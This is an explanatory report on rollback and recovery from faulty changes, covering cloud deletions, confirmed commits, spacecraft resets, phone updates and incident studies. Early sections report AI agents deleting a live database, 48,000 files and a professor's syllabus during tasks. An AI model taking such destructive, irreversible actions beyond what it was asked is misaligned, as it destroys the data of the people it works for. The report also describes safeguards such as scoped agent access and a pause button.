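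The deletion at UniSuper, an Australian pension fund with more than 600,000 members, involved no AI agent. Google staff had left one setting blank when they created the fund's private cloud, a group of servers reserved for it. According to Google Cloud's *Sharing details on a recent incident impacting one of our customers* (2024), the system filled the blank with a one-year term. When the year ended, it deleted the private cloud and sent no warning, because it warned customers only about deletions they had requested.

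UniSuper and Google said in a joint statement (UniSuper, 2024) that the fund had duplicated its systems in two places, and that the deletion removed both copies. Such duplicates protect against a fire or power failure at one site, but not against a command that applies to both. Online services were inaccessible for nine days, according to iTnews' *UniSuper's Google cloud deletion traced to "blank parameter" in setup*.

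UniSuper credited backups at another provider with limiting the loss. Google Cloud later said that backups in a separate Google storage service also survived and were "instrumental" in the recovery, so The Pragmatic Engineer went too far in concluding that, without the other provider, the fund would have lost everything it kept with Google. The automatic deletion reached neither set of backups. Using a second provider is a good way to keep backups out of reach of such a deletion, and it also protects against losing the whole account with the first.

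### More deletions by AI agents

Agents continued to delete data after Railway's change. In July a developer gave Claude Opus 5 direct access to the live database of a personal website. According to a Russian report based on the developer's Reddit post (Antipov, 2026, *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*), the agent used a tool that empties a temporary "shadow" database before comparing two database layouts. The agent gave the tool the address of the live database instead of the shadow one, and the tool wiped all 22 tables. Backups and other sources restored much of the data, but the developer had to rebuild parts of the site.

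Abdelwahab writes that agents tend to continue after a mistake and sometimes make it worse. This agent stopped to check the damage and told the developer what it had done. Quick warnings like this are valuable when soft-deleted data can be recovered only for a limited time, but they cannot replace a missing backup.

In September, a Claude Code agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds (Fadilpašić, 2026, *'I broke something'*). In another case, Claude deleted a law professor's syllabus and a year of lecture notes after the professor asked it to renumber pages (Tom's Hardware, *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*).

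A case in Sweden is less certain. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* relays a newspaper's claim, based on unnamed sources, that an agent deleted a finished season of a competition show. The backup system had also failed, so editors had to edit the season again from the raw footage. The broadcaster, TV4, investigated and blamed "the human factor" instead of AI. Both accounts could be true if a person gave the agent more access than it needed.

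Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage with no attacker involved. Cyera sells products that protect companies against such damage, so it has an interest in publicising the problem. The count cannot show whether agents are more dangerous than people doing the same work, which would require knowing how many tasks each completed safely.

### Claude as a first responder

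The same kind of model can help people find the change they need to undo. Alex Palcuie, an engineer on the Anthropic team that keeps Claude running, described this in *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, a talk at the QCon software conference in London in March 2026. He said that since January he had turned to Claude before his monitoring dashboards, but that Claude could not yet handle incidents alone.

Palcuie considers Claude "superhuman" at collecting evidence, because it can search many logs at once. On New Year's Eve, errors rose on the service that runs Claude Opus 4.5. Claude traced them to requests that each contained exactly 22 images, then found that about 200 accounts were sending them. Those accounts belonged to a batch of roughly 4,000 created in the same period, apparently for fraud. Without Claude, Palcuie would have reported an ordinary software bug and missed the fraud.

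Claude was much worse at working out causes. Anthropic's servers save intermediate results to avoid processing the same text again. If they lose those results, they redo the work, and the number of requests roughly doubles. Claude repeatedly mistook this for a rise in demand and recommended more servers, when engineers needed to repair the saved results. Palcuie had corrected the mistake six or seven times. Newer models may do better, but he expected similar errors in situations that nobody had written instructions for.

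He recommends asking Claude for a list of everything that changed shortly before an incident. If Claude suggests reverting one of those changes and a rollback is easy, engineers can try it. This could have helped at Rogers in 2022, where staff took about 14 hours to identify the faulty change, but only if the model had been able to reach the routers' logs.

Another Anthropic team uses Claude to respond to failures in the system that tests and builds the company's software. According to Anthropic's *Claude on call*, Claude posts its first analysis a median of 14 minutes after an incident opens. It often also writes a fix, which an engineer reviews and installs.

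### When the model is the system that is down

Anthropic's engineers have a circular dependency if they need Claude to repair Claude. The biography published with Palcuie's talk describes his "unenviable task of having to fix Claude without Claude when it goes down", which implies that the fallback is an engineer working by hand. Palcuie says he still reads logs himself, but he does not describe a standby copy of Claude for emergencies or an arrangement to use another company's model.

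Judging from the examples in the talk, a complete loss of Claude is probably less common than a partial one. On New Year's Eve, Claude could investigate errors in one of its own services because enough of Anthropic's system was still working. Anthropic also runs its models on several kinds of hardware in different clouds, so a fault in one may leave others available. But a fault in a shared part, such as the login system, could still make every copy unreachable.

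The build team also has some protection if Claude is down. Anthropic reports that ordinary rules, not AI, generate the alerts, so engineers should still receive some warning. The team's instructions for Claude are text files that people can read, including a 617-line guide to investigating one type of fault. An engineer could follow that guide without Claude, though more slowly. Anthropic does not explain what the team does when Claude is unavailable.

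A worse loop is possible, though neither account reports one. A software fault could take Claude down at the same time as the build system needed to release the fix breaks. Engineers would then have to repair the build system without Claude, its usual first responder, before they could repair Claude.

An outage at Anthropic would not break other companies' systems. Losing their repair assistant would matter only if they were having an incident at the same time. The two failures may not be independent, however, because a large cloud outage could affect both a company's services and its AI supplier. AWS customers have already lost monitoring in the same outage that affected their services.

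### Keeping people able to take over

Palcuie worries that engineers who let Claude handle the easy incidents will not learn enough to handle the hard ones. Senior responders know their systems largely because they have repaired them before. A junior engineer who has only approved Claude's suggestions might never have typed a rollback command under pressure.

By contrast, *AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues at Google, calls it "counterproductive" to artificially preserve manual skills that cannot keep up with the scale of Google's systems, and argues that engineers should design safeguards for AI agents instead. In controlled comparisons, giving engineers an AI-generated hypothesis about the cause of an incident shortened the time to bring it under control by 10%. But those results come from incidents in which the AI was working. The paper does not discuss what engineers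 would do if the model itself were down, when they would need manual skills most.

Its safeguards address much of what went wrong at PocketOS. Google's agents must have their own identities and receive only the access they need for each task, so they should not be able to pick up a developer's standing credentials. Their tools must offer a trial run that predicts a command's effect before anything changes. A separate system then checks each proposed repair and sends riskier ones to a person for approval.

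If Google's agent cannot find the cause, it hands the incident to an engineer with a record of what it has tried. Engineers also have a "Red Button" that pauses every agent's actions at once. They need it when making manual repairs because an active agent could undo their changes, as ordinary automation did at OpenAI in July 2026. The record and the button are useful in a model outage only if they do not depend on the model.

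Google also expects AI to take on more of the repair work. Papapanagiotou and colleagues warn that when agents release dozens of changes in quick succession, rolling back to an old version can also remove security patches and other corrections. They propose switching off the faulty feature, or having AI write and release a targeted patch. Switching off a feature doesn't require an AI model, but if engineers came to rely on AI-written patches instead of rollback, losing the model would deprive them of a means of repair as well as help with diagnosis.

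A company can reduce that risk by arranging a second model. GitLab's *AI Gateway* gives instructions for switching its product features to another AI supplier during an outage. Changing models normally takes about 30 to 60 minutes because it requires a new software release, so GitLab added a setting that overrides the choice of model without a code change. GitLab wrote this procedure for customers' features, but a team could do the same for its repair assistant. The switch still depends on the store that holds the setting and the system that restarts the software with it, so both have to work without the failed model.

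## Changes that cancel themselves unless confirmed

A standby AI model, an emergency login and a separate management network all need a working route to the broken system. Engineers can avoid that requirement with a change, such as a confirmed commit, that cancels itself unless they confirm it before a timer runs out. If the change locks them out, they cannot confirm it, so the old settings return.

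Network engineers set router changes to cancel themselves unless confirmed, and phone makers use a version of this method for software updates. It matters most where nobody can visit the equipment. NASA permanently lost contact with its Viking 1 lander on Mars after a faulty command in 1982. In 2023 it recovered from a similar mistake with the Voyager 2 space probe, which had a scheduled reset as a backup.

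### How a confirmed commit works

To "commit" a configuration is to put edited settings into use. Enns (2011), in *Network Configuration Protocol (NETCONF)*, sets out a standard way for programs to configure routers and similar equipment, including the rules for a confirmed commit. An appendix describes how a program can safely change one device:

1. It locks the configuration so that nobody else can edit it.
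2. It saves a copy of the current settings.
3. It loads the new settings into a draft, which does not yet affect the device, and has the device check the draft for errors.
4. It sends a commit labelled "confirmed". The device puts the draft into use and starts a timer, which runs for 600 seconds unless the program chooses another length.
5. It tests the result, for example by checking that it can still reach the device and that the device's routes look right.
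6. If the tests succeed, it sends an ordinary commit, which stops the timer and keeps the new settings.
7. It releases the lock.

The label is confusing, because a commit labelled "confirmed" still needs confirmation. If the program never sends the second commit, the device goes back to the settings it had before step 4.

The device also reverts early if it restarts or if the session that made the change ends. The timer is still necessary because a session can stay open after its connection stops working. If a new filter silently discards the engineer's messages, the device may take a long time to detect that she is disconnected.

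Some harmless changes, such as giving the device a new address, also end the session. For these, the program can set the device to keep the new settings when the session ends, then reconnect and confirm the change with a code it supplied earlier. The timer keeps running, so the device still reverts if the program cannot reconnect.

The first step locks the configuration because the reversal can also remove changes that colleagues made while the timer was running. Enns strongly recommends this lock for any configuration that several people share. On a Juniper router, up to 32 people can edit the configuration at once, and by default a commit by any of them activates everyone's edits.

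Juniper's equivalent command is "commit confirmed", which also defaults to ten minutes. The router displays a warning that it will roll back, and the engineer can look up how much time is left. Juniper's *Commit the Candidate Configuration Only After Confirmation Using NETCONF* lists a timer range from one second to 4,294,967,295 seconds (about 136 years). A program can also postpone the rollback indefinitely by repeating the confirmed commit before each deadline. A very long timer or repeated postponement could leave a locked-out engineer waiting far too long.

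The NETCONF standard makes confirmed commits optional, so a manufacturer can leave them out. Juniper does not support them for its "ephemeral" database, a separate store for settings that programs need to change quickly. As a result, some of the changes that people have the least time to check lack this protection.

### A filter that locks out its author

Juniper's *Configure a Filter to Block Telnet and SSH Access* teaches engineers to write a filter that can easily lock them out. The filter accepts remote logins to a router only from a small block of addresses on the link to a neighbouring router. Juniper warns that anyone connected from another address will lose the connection as soon as the filter takes effect.

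Suppose an engineer at home applies this filter at 2 p.m. but has forgotten to permit her own address. She cannot reach the neighbouring router, and the nearest colleague is a five-hour drive from the building. The table compares an ordinary commit with a confirmed commit that has a ten-minute timer.

| Time | Ordinary commit | Confirmed commit |
|---|---|---|
| 2:00 p.m. | The filter takes effect and her session stops | The filter takes effect and her session stops |
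| 2:02 p.m. | She sends a colleague to the building | She waits |
| 2:10 p.m. | She is still locked out | The router restores the old settings |
| 2:11 p.m. | She is still locked out | She logs in and corrects the filter |
| 7:02 p.m. | Her colleague arrives and removes the filter | The corrected filter has been running for hours |

Customers' traffic continues in both cases because this filter blocks only logins to the router. If she had also blocked the company's email by mistake, the timer would have limited that outage to about ten minutes as well.

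The router already has the old settings, so it can restore them without detecting the lockout, finding its cause or receiving a message from outside. The length of the outage therefore depends almost entirely on the timer, and no longer on how long it takes to identify the change and reach the equipment. A shorter timer ends a lockout sooner but leaves less time for testing. Enns uses 120 seconds in an example, which is enough for a program to run a few checks but would rush a person.

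The engineer should also open a second session before she confirms, because typing in the first one proves only that an existing connection still works. A faulty change to the login system might reject new sessions without interrupting existing ones, as happened to Facebook staff using Google Docs in 2021.

A checklist reproduced in Tenable's *2.1 Ensure 'Protect RE' Firewall Filter is set for inbound traffic* strongly advises engineers to use a confirmed commit every time they change a filter that protects the router itself. O'Reilly's *RE Protection Case Study* also tells engineers to have console access ready, meaning a direct connection to the router's maintenance port.

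The second precaution is worthwhile because the reversal can fail. *Juniper Routing Engine Firewall Templates*, an engineer's collection of ready-made filters, mentions cases in which "even an automatic rollback did not restore access", but does not explain them. A software bug may have left the rejected filter active after the router restored the old settings.

### Engineers who forget to confirm

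A confirmed commit also reverses good changes if nobody confirms them. One engineer on NANOG, a mailing list for North American network operators, sets the router's timer to five minutes and keeps an electronic egg timer next to the keyboard, set to three. Without the egg timer, the engineer forgets to confirm and loses the change. The router beeps only after it has reversed the change, which the engineer considers one of the most annoying things about Juniper's software.

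DeLong replied that the lost settings are easy to recover. The router records the reversal as another commit and stores the unconfirmed settings as the previous version, so an engineer who forgot to confirm can restore them with two commands, usually within a few minutes.

Recovery can take much more work when someone forgets to use a confirmed commit. The same engineer described a colleague who applied a bad change with an ordinary commit and logged out. Another colleague had to reach the router through an out-of-band console to undo the change.

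### Viking 1 loses its aim

The Viking 1 lander reached Mars in July 1976 and was still sending pictures and weather reports more than six years later. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which ran the mission for NASA, expected it to continue until 1994. One of the lander's two radio receivers had failed, and the other worked only through the main antenna. Communication in both directions therefore depended on a stored program that kept this antenna pointed at Earth (Mudgway, 1983, *Telecommunications and Data Acquisition Systems Support for the Viking 1975 Mission*).

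The Viking 1 lander's batteries were wearing out, so engineers wrote new instructions for charging them. A ground station sent these on 19 November 1982, and the lander's computer overwrote the antenna's pointing data with them. The lander's next transmission never arrived. NASA's *Viking 1* dates the loss to 11 November, but Mudgway's date of 19 November is more reliable because it comes from a detailed log of the recovery effort, published within months.

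Engineers first suspected a switch that cuts the power when the voltage falls too low. About a week later they discovered the overwritten data. They used an old simulation program to calculate where the antenna would point if the computer read the battery figures as directions. It would point at Earth only by chance, on particular days and at particular times.

The ground stations transmitted at 80 kilowatts, which the engineers calculated should be strong enough for the lander to pick up commands from the side. But staff had to enter the commands by hand, and in early December they left a necessary sequence out of three sets, making them useless. New software later let the stations send 30 commands every 20 minutes. On 6 February 1983 they sent 312 commands, again with no result.

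In January 1982, JPL had installed a program on the lander in case its last receiver failed. After about eight weeks without a command from Earth, the program would start switching on the transmitter at regular intervals. A station listened for one of these transmissions on 3 February 1983 and detected nothing.

Like a confirmed commit, this fallback acted when no message came. But it only switched on the transmitter and did not restore the antenna's aim. The November command had destroyed the pointing data that the fallback needed to reach Earth.

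JPL's *Attempts to Communicate to Viking Lander 1 Concluded* (1983) announced in April that engineers probably could not regain contact. They planned to listen for another automatic transmission on 5 May, but they never heard from the lander again. They could not confirm that the overwritten data was the only problem, and they also considered that the computer might have lost power. If the computer was still running, a timer that restored the old pointing data from a protected copy might have saved the mission.

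### Voyager 2's scheduled reset

On 21 July 2023, a series of planned commands accidentally turned Voyager 2's antenna two degrees away from Earth. The probe was 19.9 billion kilometres away, far enough that the error stopped it from receiving ordinary commands or returning data.

According to JPL's *NASA Mission Update* (2023), Voyager 2 resets its orientation several times a year to keep its antenna pointing at Earth. The next reset was due on 15 October, 86 days after the mistake. JPL expected it to restore contact without help from the ground.

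Engineers found a faster way to restore contact. By 1 August they had used several antennas to detect the probe's carrier signal, which was too faint to yield data but showed that the probe was still operating. A station in Canberra, Australia, then sent a powerful signal, which JPL called a "shout", telling the probe to turn its antenna back toward Earth. The command took 18.5 hours to arrive, and engineers waited 37 hours to learn whether it had worked. Data began to arrive again on 4 August, 14 days after the mistake.

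JPL had warned that the shout to Voyager 2 might fail. A failure would probably have meant losing ten more weeks of data but not the spacecraft, because the faulty command had changed the antenna's direction without affecting the reset program, which was due to run in October. Viking 1 also had a fallback, but engineers could not rely on it to restore contact because they had overwritten the data it needed.

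Unlike a confirmed commit, a scheduled reset happens on a fixed date whether or not anyone has confirmed that the probe is working. It can therefore correct mistakes that nobody has noticed, but the wait may last months. A confirmed commit would also have needed a long timer, because the probe's signal to Earth and the confirmation back would have taken at least 37 hours, plus the time engineers needed to check the data. A ten-minute timer would have run out before any confirmation could arrive, reversing even correct commands.

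### Phones that keep the previous version

Many Android phones use "A/B updates", which apply the same idea to an entire operating system. The phone's storage has two slots, each with room for a copy of the system. The owner can keep using the phone while it runs from slot A and installs the new version in slot B.

At the next restart, the bootloader, a small program that runs before the operating system, tries to start the new version from slot B. It makes only a few attempts. If the new version starts and passes its checks, it marks slot B as successful. If the attempts run out first, the bootloader returns to slot A, where the old version is still intact.

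The mark of success serves as the second commit, and the number of attempts replaces the timer. The phone can return to the old system without a network connection or a technician. The bootloader can count failed starts even if the new system crashes immediately, because it runs first and the update to the system in slot B does not have to change it.

The checks may still be too easy to pass. A phone that starts normally but cannot make calls could mark the new version as successful. Soon afterwards, it may also lose the ability to return to the old version. To save space, newer Android phones can keep one full copy of the system and store an update as a set of differences. After a successful start, they merge the differences into the full copy, which overwrites the old version.

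Even two complete copies protect only what they contain. Photographs, messages and apps' data are stored in a separate area that both versions share. If a new version damages or converts that data, switching back to the old version does not undo the change. A Windows computer with two copies of its operating system could likewise have stayed in the CrowdStrike boot loop if both copies had loaded the faulty file from a shared folder.

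Android also limits how old a version a phone can run, because an attacker might otherwise install one with a known security hole. A phone can record the oldest version allowed and block anything older. It should raise that limit only after the new version has started successfully. Otherwise, the phone could be left with a new version that doesn't work and an old one that is blocked.

### What automatic reversal cannot undo

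The timer has to run on something the change cannot break. A router can count to ten minutes while a bad filter locks everyone out, but not if the change has frozen the software that runs the timer. In Meta's scheduler incident, a timer inside the scheduler would have stopped when the scheduler did. Putting the timer in a separate, simpler part of the system avoids this problem. Android does this by counting boot attempts in the bootloader.

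The timer does not protect against faults that appear after confirmation. A proposed correction to the Internet Engineering Task Force's (IETF) NETCONF standard, listed in *Errata Held for Document Update*, would state that a successful confirming commit "cannot be reverted". An engineer could still restore the old settings by hand, but would need a connection to do it. At OpenAI in 2024, stored DNS answers hid the damage for about 20 minutes, so someone who tested the change for ten minutes would probably have confirmed it.

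A longer timer would catch more of these faults, but an engineer who locked herself out would have to wait longer. NETCONF allows a reasonable compromise because a second confirmed commit restarts the timer with a new length. An engineer could set the timer to five minutes, check that she can still log in, and then extend it to an hour while she watches for slower faults. An immediate lockout would end after five minutes, and the change would remain reversible for the rest of the hour.

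A timer that restores old settings does not bring back deleted data, so one on PocketOS's settings would not have recovered the database that the AI agent deleted. A timer also cannot undo a change to a database's format, so engineers still need Hilton's precaution of first releasing a version of the software that can handle the new format.

Reversing a change on one device may also leave others broken. Rogers' distribution routers might have restored the deleted filter automatically in 2022, but the core routers they had already crashed might still have needed a restart. Changes to many devices are also harder to reverse together. Enns recommends locking all the devices, testing them together and making the change permanent only if every test succeeds, but considers a complete guarantee across devices "prohibitively expensive". If one router loses contact just before the confirmation arrives,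 it can return to the old settings while the others keep the new ones.

Automatic reversal can also undo a good change. If an engineer's home internet fails while the timer is running, the router will reverse the change even though it worked. Having a program confirm changes removes the risk that an engineer will forget to, but a faulty test can then approve bad changes or reject good ones, much as AWS's health checks rejected working load balancers in October 2025.

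## What the cases share and how well rollback limits fast changes

None of the outages at Facebook, Google, OpenAI or Rogers ended because a timer automatically reversed the change. Engineers had to find another way into the broken systems, and in most of the well-documented failures, getting in and making repairs took longer than finding the faulty change. Rollback looks more effective in studies of larger collections of incidents, because they include faults that engineers reversed within minutes, which seldom become famous. These studies also describe damage and overload that remained after engineers restored the old version.

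### Twelve failures compared

In the table, the time to identify the change starts at the change or, if its time is unknown, at the first errors. Recovery means full service unless the cell gives another end point. A blank cell means the published accounts give no figure.

| Failure | Loss | Time to identify the change | From then to recovery | What restored access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viking 1, 1982 | Connection, old state | About a week | Never | Nothing |
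| Google, 2019 | Tools, old state | 1 h 16 min | 3 h 9 min | Lower priority for other traffic, a rebuilt configuration |
| Facebook, 2021 | Connection, tools | | | Engineers at the data centres |
| AWS, December 2021 | Tools, information | | | Less traffic on the congested network |
| Rogers, 2022 | Connection, tools, staff phones | About 14 h | About 12 h | Site visits, other operators' SIM cards |
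| Voyager 2, 2023 | Connection | | | A very strong radio signal |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | A target able to receive the fix | At most 1 h 18 min | About 10 d 19 h (99% of sensors) | Restarts, technicians at each computer |
| OpenAI, 2024 | Tools | 25 min | 4 h 22 min | Less load and more capacity on the API servers |
| AWS, October 2025 | Tools, old state | 50 min | 13 h 12 min (EC2) | Operators repairing DNS records by hand |
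| Cloudflare, November 2025 | Permission | 2 h 9 min | 3 h 29 min | A route around the failing proxies |
| PocketOS, 2026 | Old state | Under 10 min | 2 to 3 days | A copy that Railway held |
| Meta's scheduler, date unpublished | Tools | | | A tool that works without the scheduler |

In seven of the eight rows with an entry for both times, diagnosis was the shorter part. Rogers is the exception because its engineers had lost the logs and phones they needed to work out what had happened. OpenAI's engineers could still monitor their systems, so they found the cause quickly but could not act on it. Rogers most needed an independent management network, whereas OpenAI needed reserved capacity for administrators' commands.

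These times depend partly on when an incident is counted as over. Google Cloud's status page lists the 2019 incident as ending at 3:40 p.m., half an hour before the time the company's detailed account gives for full recovery. At Cloudflare, most traffic returned 53 minutes after engineers identified the bot file, so if recovery is measured to that point, diagnosis took longer than recovery there too.

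Engineers usually regained access through something the faulty change had not affected, such as a person beside the equipment, a phone on another network or a backup stored elsewhere. Even then, few could simply load the old version. Google had to rebuild its configuration, and Rogers had to disconnect equipment before it could restore service.

Several changes also affected far more equipment than intended. Google Cloud said the 2019 change was meant for a few servers in a single region but took effect on many more across several regions. AWS's mistyped command in 2017 and Cloudflare's clean-up program in 2026 also acted on more than intended. A change that affects more equipment does more harm and is more likely to affect the tools engineers need for the repair.

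### Why famous outages make rollback look worse

Suppose a company makes 1,000 faulty changes, reverses 990 of them within minutes and struggles for hours to reverse the other ten. It publishes detailed reports on those ten. Anyone who reads only the reports will conclude that rollback always fails, although it worked 99% of the time.

The public record does have this bias. For *CloudIR-Bench*, Tran, Ha and colleagues (2026) searched nine cloud-based services' incident reports for ones that gave both a cause and a remedy. They rejected three services because most of their reports lacked enough detail, and AWS because it had published only 17 reports. Even among the remaining five, many reports stated only that the problem was over. A fault that engineers reversed quickly could easily result in only a report like this.

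Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2021) saw the same problem in the data for *Understanding and Detecting Software Upgrade Failures in Distributed Systems*. They studied failures that users had reported to developers, and warned that users who fixed a failure by going back to the old version might never have reported it.

Famous outages help explain how rollback fails, but they are very poor evidence of how often it fails. Short lockouts also go unreported, so the lack of a published report doesn't mean a rollback went smoothly.

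### How often rollback ends an incident

A company's internal records avoid some of this bias. Govindan, Minei and colleagues (2016), in *Evolve or Die*, analysed all 103 post-mortems that Google had written about its network failures over two years. Nearly 70 of the failures happened while staff were working on the equipment that failed, for example to upgrade it or install new software. Google scheduled 58 such jobs in a typical week, so most evidently caused no major failure. The researchers could not calculate a failure rate, because Google writes a post-mortem only for the first failure of each kind and does not document every automated job.

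About 80% of the failures lasted between 10 and 100 minutes, although Google allowed its most important traffic only a few minutes of downtime a month. Some of the shortest failures had an obvious cause because errors began right after a step in planned work. Govindan and colleagues did not count how many failures ended with a rollback.

Some of Google's repair channels failed along with the network. Google ran the control plane in its data centres and on one of its long-distance networks over a separate, out-of-band network. Complete failures of that out-of-band network caused three of the outages. In another outage, engineers were slow to find the cause because both sets of monitoring equipment were inside the cluster that failed.

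In a few failures, automation had shut down every copy of a control plane, and the researchers recommended that it refuse to stop the last one. Three years later, in the 2019 outage, Google's maintenance automation again stopped every copy at several locations, so the company had evidently not applied the recommendation everywhere.

The figures on rollback come from two studies of serious incidents at Microsoft. Satarin's talk *How to Fight Production Incidents?* (2023) summarised the study of the same name by Ghosh and colleagues, which covered 152 incidents at Microsoft Teams. In *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025) later examined incidents in Microsoft's generative AI services between 2020 and early 2024, but did not publish their sample size.

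| How the incident ended | Microsoft Teams | Generative AI services |
|---|---|---|
| Rollback | 22.4% | 15.2% |
| Infrastructure change, such as added capacity | 21.1% | 12.1% |
| Fix by an outside party | 15.8% | 10.0% |
| Corrected settings | 13.2% | 13.0% |
| Improvised fix | 11.8% | 22.4% |
| New code | 7.9% | 7.6% |
| Recovery without intervention | 7.9% | 19.7% |

Rollback was the most common remedy at Teams and ended two to three times as many incidents as new code did. It was also much quicker than correcting code or settings by hand. This supports Google's rule of rolling back first.

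The percentages are not success rates, because neither set of figures includes rollbacks that engineers tried without success. Many incidents also began with worn-out hardware or a fault at another company, so there was no change to reverse. When the cause at Teams was a bad configuration, engineers rolled back in 47% of cases and corrected the settings in 21%.

Ghosh and colleagues also found that in 30% of the Teams incidents, the repair was late even though engineers knew the cause. The researchers blamed poor documentation and procedures, and manual steps. The delays in the twelve failures above are therefore extreme examples of a common problem. The study excluded about 35% of otherwise eligible incidents because they had no complete post-mortem, so the true share of delayed repairs could be higher or lower.

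Experiments can measure directly how often rollback succeeds. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) tested upgrades to the AI components of embodied agents, which act through a robot or simulated body. The researchers introduced faults such as sensor noise after each upgrade, and the system returned safely to the old version in 79.6% of attempts. The agents' performance recovered only partly. These faults were artificial, so the result is weak evidence about data centres, but it is a reason not to treat a rollback feature as a guarantee.

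### Upgrades that damage the data

Zhang and colleagues studied 123 upgrade failures in eight widely used open-source systems, most of which store or process data across many machines. They excluded faults that would also occur on a fresh installation of the new version. About two thirds of the failures came from incompatibility between the old and new versions.

In 67% of cases, the failure affected all or most users, compared with 24% of failures in an earlier study that covered bugs of every kind. Twenty failures lost or corrupted data, and 34 brought down the whole cluster. These figures probably exaggerate the danger of a typical upgrade, because people are more likely to report failures they cannot fix by rolling back.

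One failure involved HDFS, a system that stores files across many machines. The new version skipped part of the old version's file index when reading it, then saved an incomplete index in its own format. The next time it loaded that index, every file was missing. Reinstalling the old version would not repair the index, so operators would also need a copy of the index from before the upgrade.

Better testing could catch many of these failures before release. Zhang and colleagues found that more than 70% could be triggered by running the developers' existing tests during an upgrade. They built a tool that did this and found 20 new failures. A later tool, *UpFuzz* (Han, P C and colleagues, 2026), still found bugs, including six that crash a cluster and four that lose or corrupt data.

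### Outages that continue after the cause is gone

A metastable failure outlasts its cause, most often because programs keep retrying unanswered requests. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) also describes a mechanism that involves a cache.

Suppose a database can answer 300 requests a second. A cache in front of it answers 90% of requests from stored copies, so the service can handle 3,000 a second. A faulty release then empties the cache, and all 3,000 requests reach the database, ten times what it can handle. Engineers reverse the release, but the cache is still empty. It can refill only with answers from the database, which is too overloaded to provide many. The engineers may have to turn most users away until the cache has refilled.

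According to Huang and colleagues, a system recovers by itself only if its load falls below what it can handle in its weakened state. A rollback removes the original disturbance, but it does not remove the extra load from retries or restore the capacity lost to an empty cache. A system that would recover from a brief disturbance may not recover from a longer or larger one, so a rollback that would have worked after two minutes may fail after twenty.

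Researchers searched hundreds of incident reports and identified 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations, 21 of them from public reports. At least four of AWS's 15 major outages over a decade were metastable failures, including the one in December 2021. Engineers' mistakes and hidden bugs set off about 45% of the public cases. The failures most often lasted four to ten hours, and one lasted more than three days.

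Engineers rolled back a configuration in only three of the 21 public cases, and each time they also took other measures, such as restarting servers or rejecting requests. They directly reduced the load in more than 55% of cases. That percentage partly reflects how the researchers searched for cases, because they treated heavy load reduction as a sign of a metastable failure. They also had to judge some cases from vague reports.

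Companies cannot easily find these weaknesses in advance. *Analyzing Metastable Failures*, by Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, describes testing alone as infeasible because there are too many combinations of conditions to try. Companies can still prepare by giving engineers a quick way to reject requests.

### The argument for rollback as the brake

Changes to large systems now often spread faster than anyone can check their effects. One response is to treat the ability to reverse them as the real brake. The argument goes like this:

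1. People approve a change before it does any harm, so they have to judge it by tests and past experience.
2. After approval, the change can reach every machine within minutes or seconds.
3. The harm becomes visible only when the change is already running.
4. The damage therefore depends mainly on how quickly people can reverse the change.

The damage from a faulty change is roughly harm per minute × (minutes to notice + minutes to reverse). The formula has no term for approval because it covers only changes that somebody has already approved.

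The failures at Rogers, OpenAI and CrowdStrike support the first step, since each company's checks let a harmful change through. In December 2025, Cloudflare kept an outage to 25 minutes by quickly reversing the change that caused it, which supports the last step.

Rollback also lets companies change their systems often, which can make those systems safer. Govindan and colleagues argued against changing Google's network less often, even though many failures occur during maintenance. They said that frequent small changes are easier to check than one big change a year, and that rare changes rely on procedures that staff seldom practise. When Google introduces a new network feature, it keeps the old method available and gives operators a "big red button" to switch back at once.

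But this argument undervalues approval. The changes that reviewers stop cause no outages, so nobody writes reports about them. The public record is therefore as biased against approval as against rollback. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that companies could prevent many upgrade failures with better tests. Approval also sets the scope of a change. After a mistake took hundreds of network devices out of service instead of two, Google began to require two lists for such changes, one of the devices to switch off and one of those to leave running. If the lists conflict, the software rejects the change.

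People also have to be willing to roll back. Visser, a reliability engineer, reversed a faulty release on a website that had never rolled one back in about ten years. Colleagues were outraged, mainly because everyone else's work in that release had to wait another week. Goedecke writes in *Keep incidents boring* that some engineers dislike rolling back because it feels like admitting defeat. A company that makes rollbacks routine avoids losing time during an outage to arguments about whether to roll back.

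### What rollback cannot limit

A rollback can begin only after someone notices the harm. CrowdStrike's update crashed about 8.5 million computers in 78 minutes, an average of roughly 109,000 a minute. At that rate, a reversal after ten minutes would still have left more than a million computers for their owners to repair. At PocketOS, the deletion took nine seconds, so no human supervisor could have stopped it halfway.

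The faulty change can also disable the rollback, as it did in most of the twelve failures. The formula doesn't account for this because it treats the time to reverse a change as independent of the harm. In practice, a change with a wide reach tends to increase both, because it hurts more users each minute and is more likely to break the network, login system or tools that would shorten the outage. The most damaging changes may therefore be the hardest to reverse, which would be a serious weakness in rollback as a safeguard.

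Even a successful rollback cannot undo some harm. Delta could repair its servers but could not put passengers on flights it had already cancelled, and restoring Rogers' service could not recover the time lost by people who had been unable to reach 9-1-1 during its outage. Information that a faulty setting exposes stays exposed after someone corrects the setting.

Rollback is still useful despite these objections, because a 25-minute outage does far less harm than a 26-hour one. But the objections do mean that a company should not approve a risky change everywhere at once merely because it has a rollback tool.

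### How staged rollout helps

Staged rollout partly answers each objection. It limits how many users a fault can affect before anyone notices, and it keeps the rest of the system working well enough to take over traffic and run the repair tools, as in the scheduler failure that Lopreiato and colleagues described.

How much a staged rollout helps depends on how long the fault stays hidden. Suppose a company sends a change to 1% of its machines and doubles the number every ten minutes. A fault that becomes visible after 15 minutes will have reached 2% of the machines, while one that takes 65 minutes will have reached 64%. Waiting longer between stages and checking for the right symptoms can both limit the spread.

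Google has used much slower schedules. Govindan and colleagues describe how it updated the software on the switches that connect its servers, starting with 0.1% of the switches in a small cluster, then watching for days or a week before each larger step. A full rollout could take several weeks, which is sensible for an ordinary improvement but far too slow for an urgent security patch.

Cloudflare combines staging with frequent releases. It runs separate copies of Workers, its service for running customers' programs, for different groups of customers. It updates the copy for free customers first, so they bear more of the risk. Cloudflare reported more than 50 releases of this software in one week in spring 2026.

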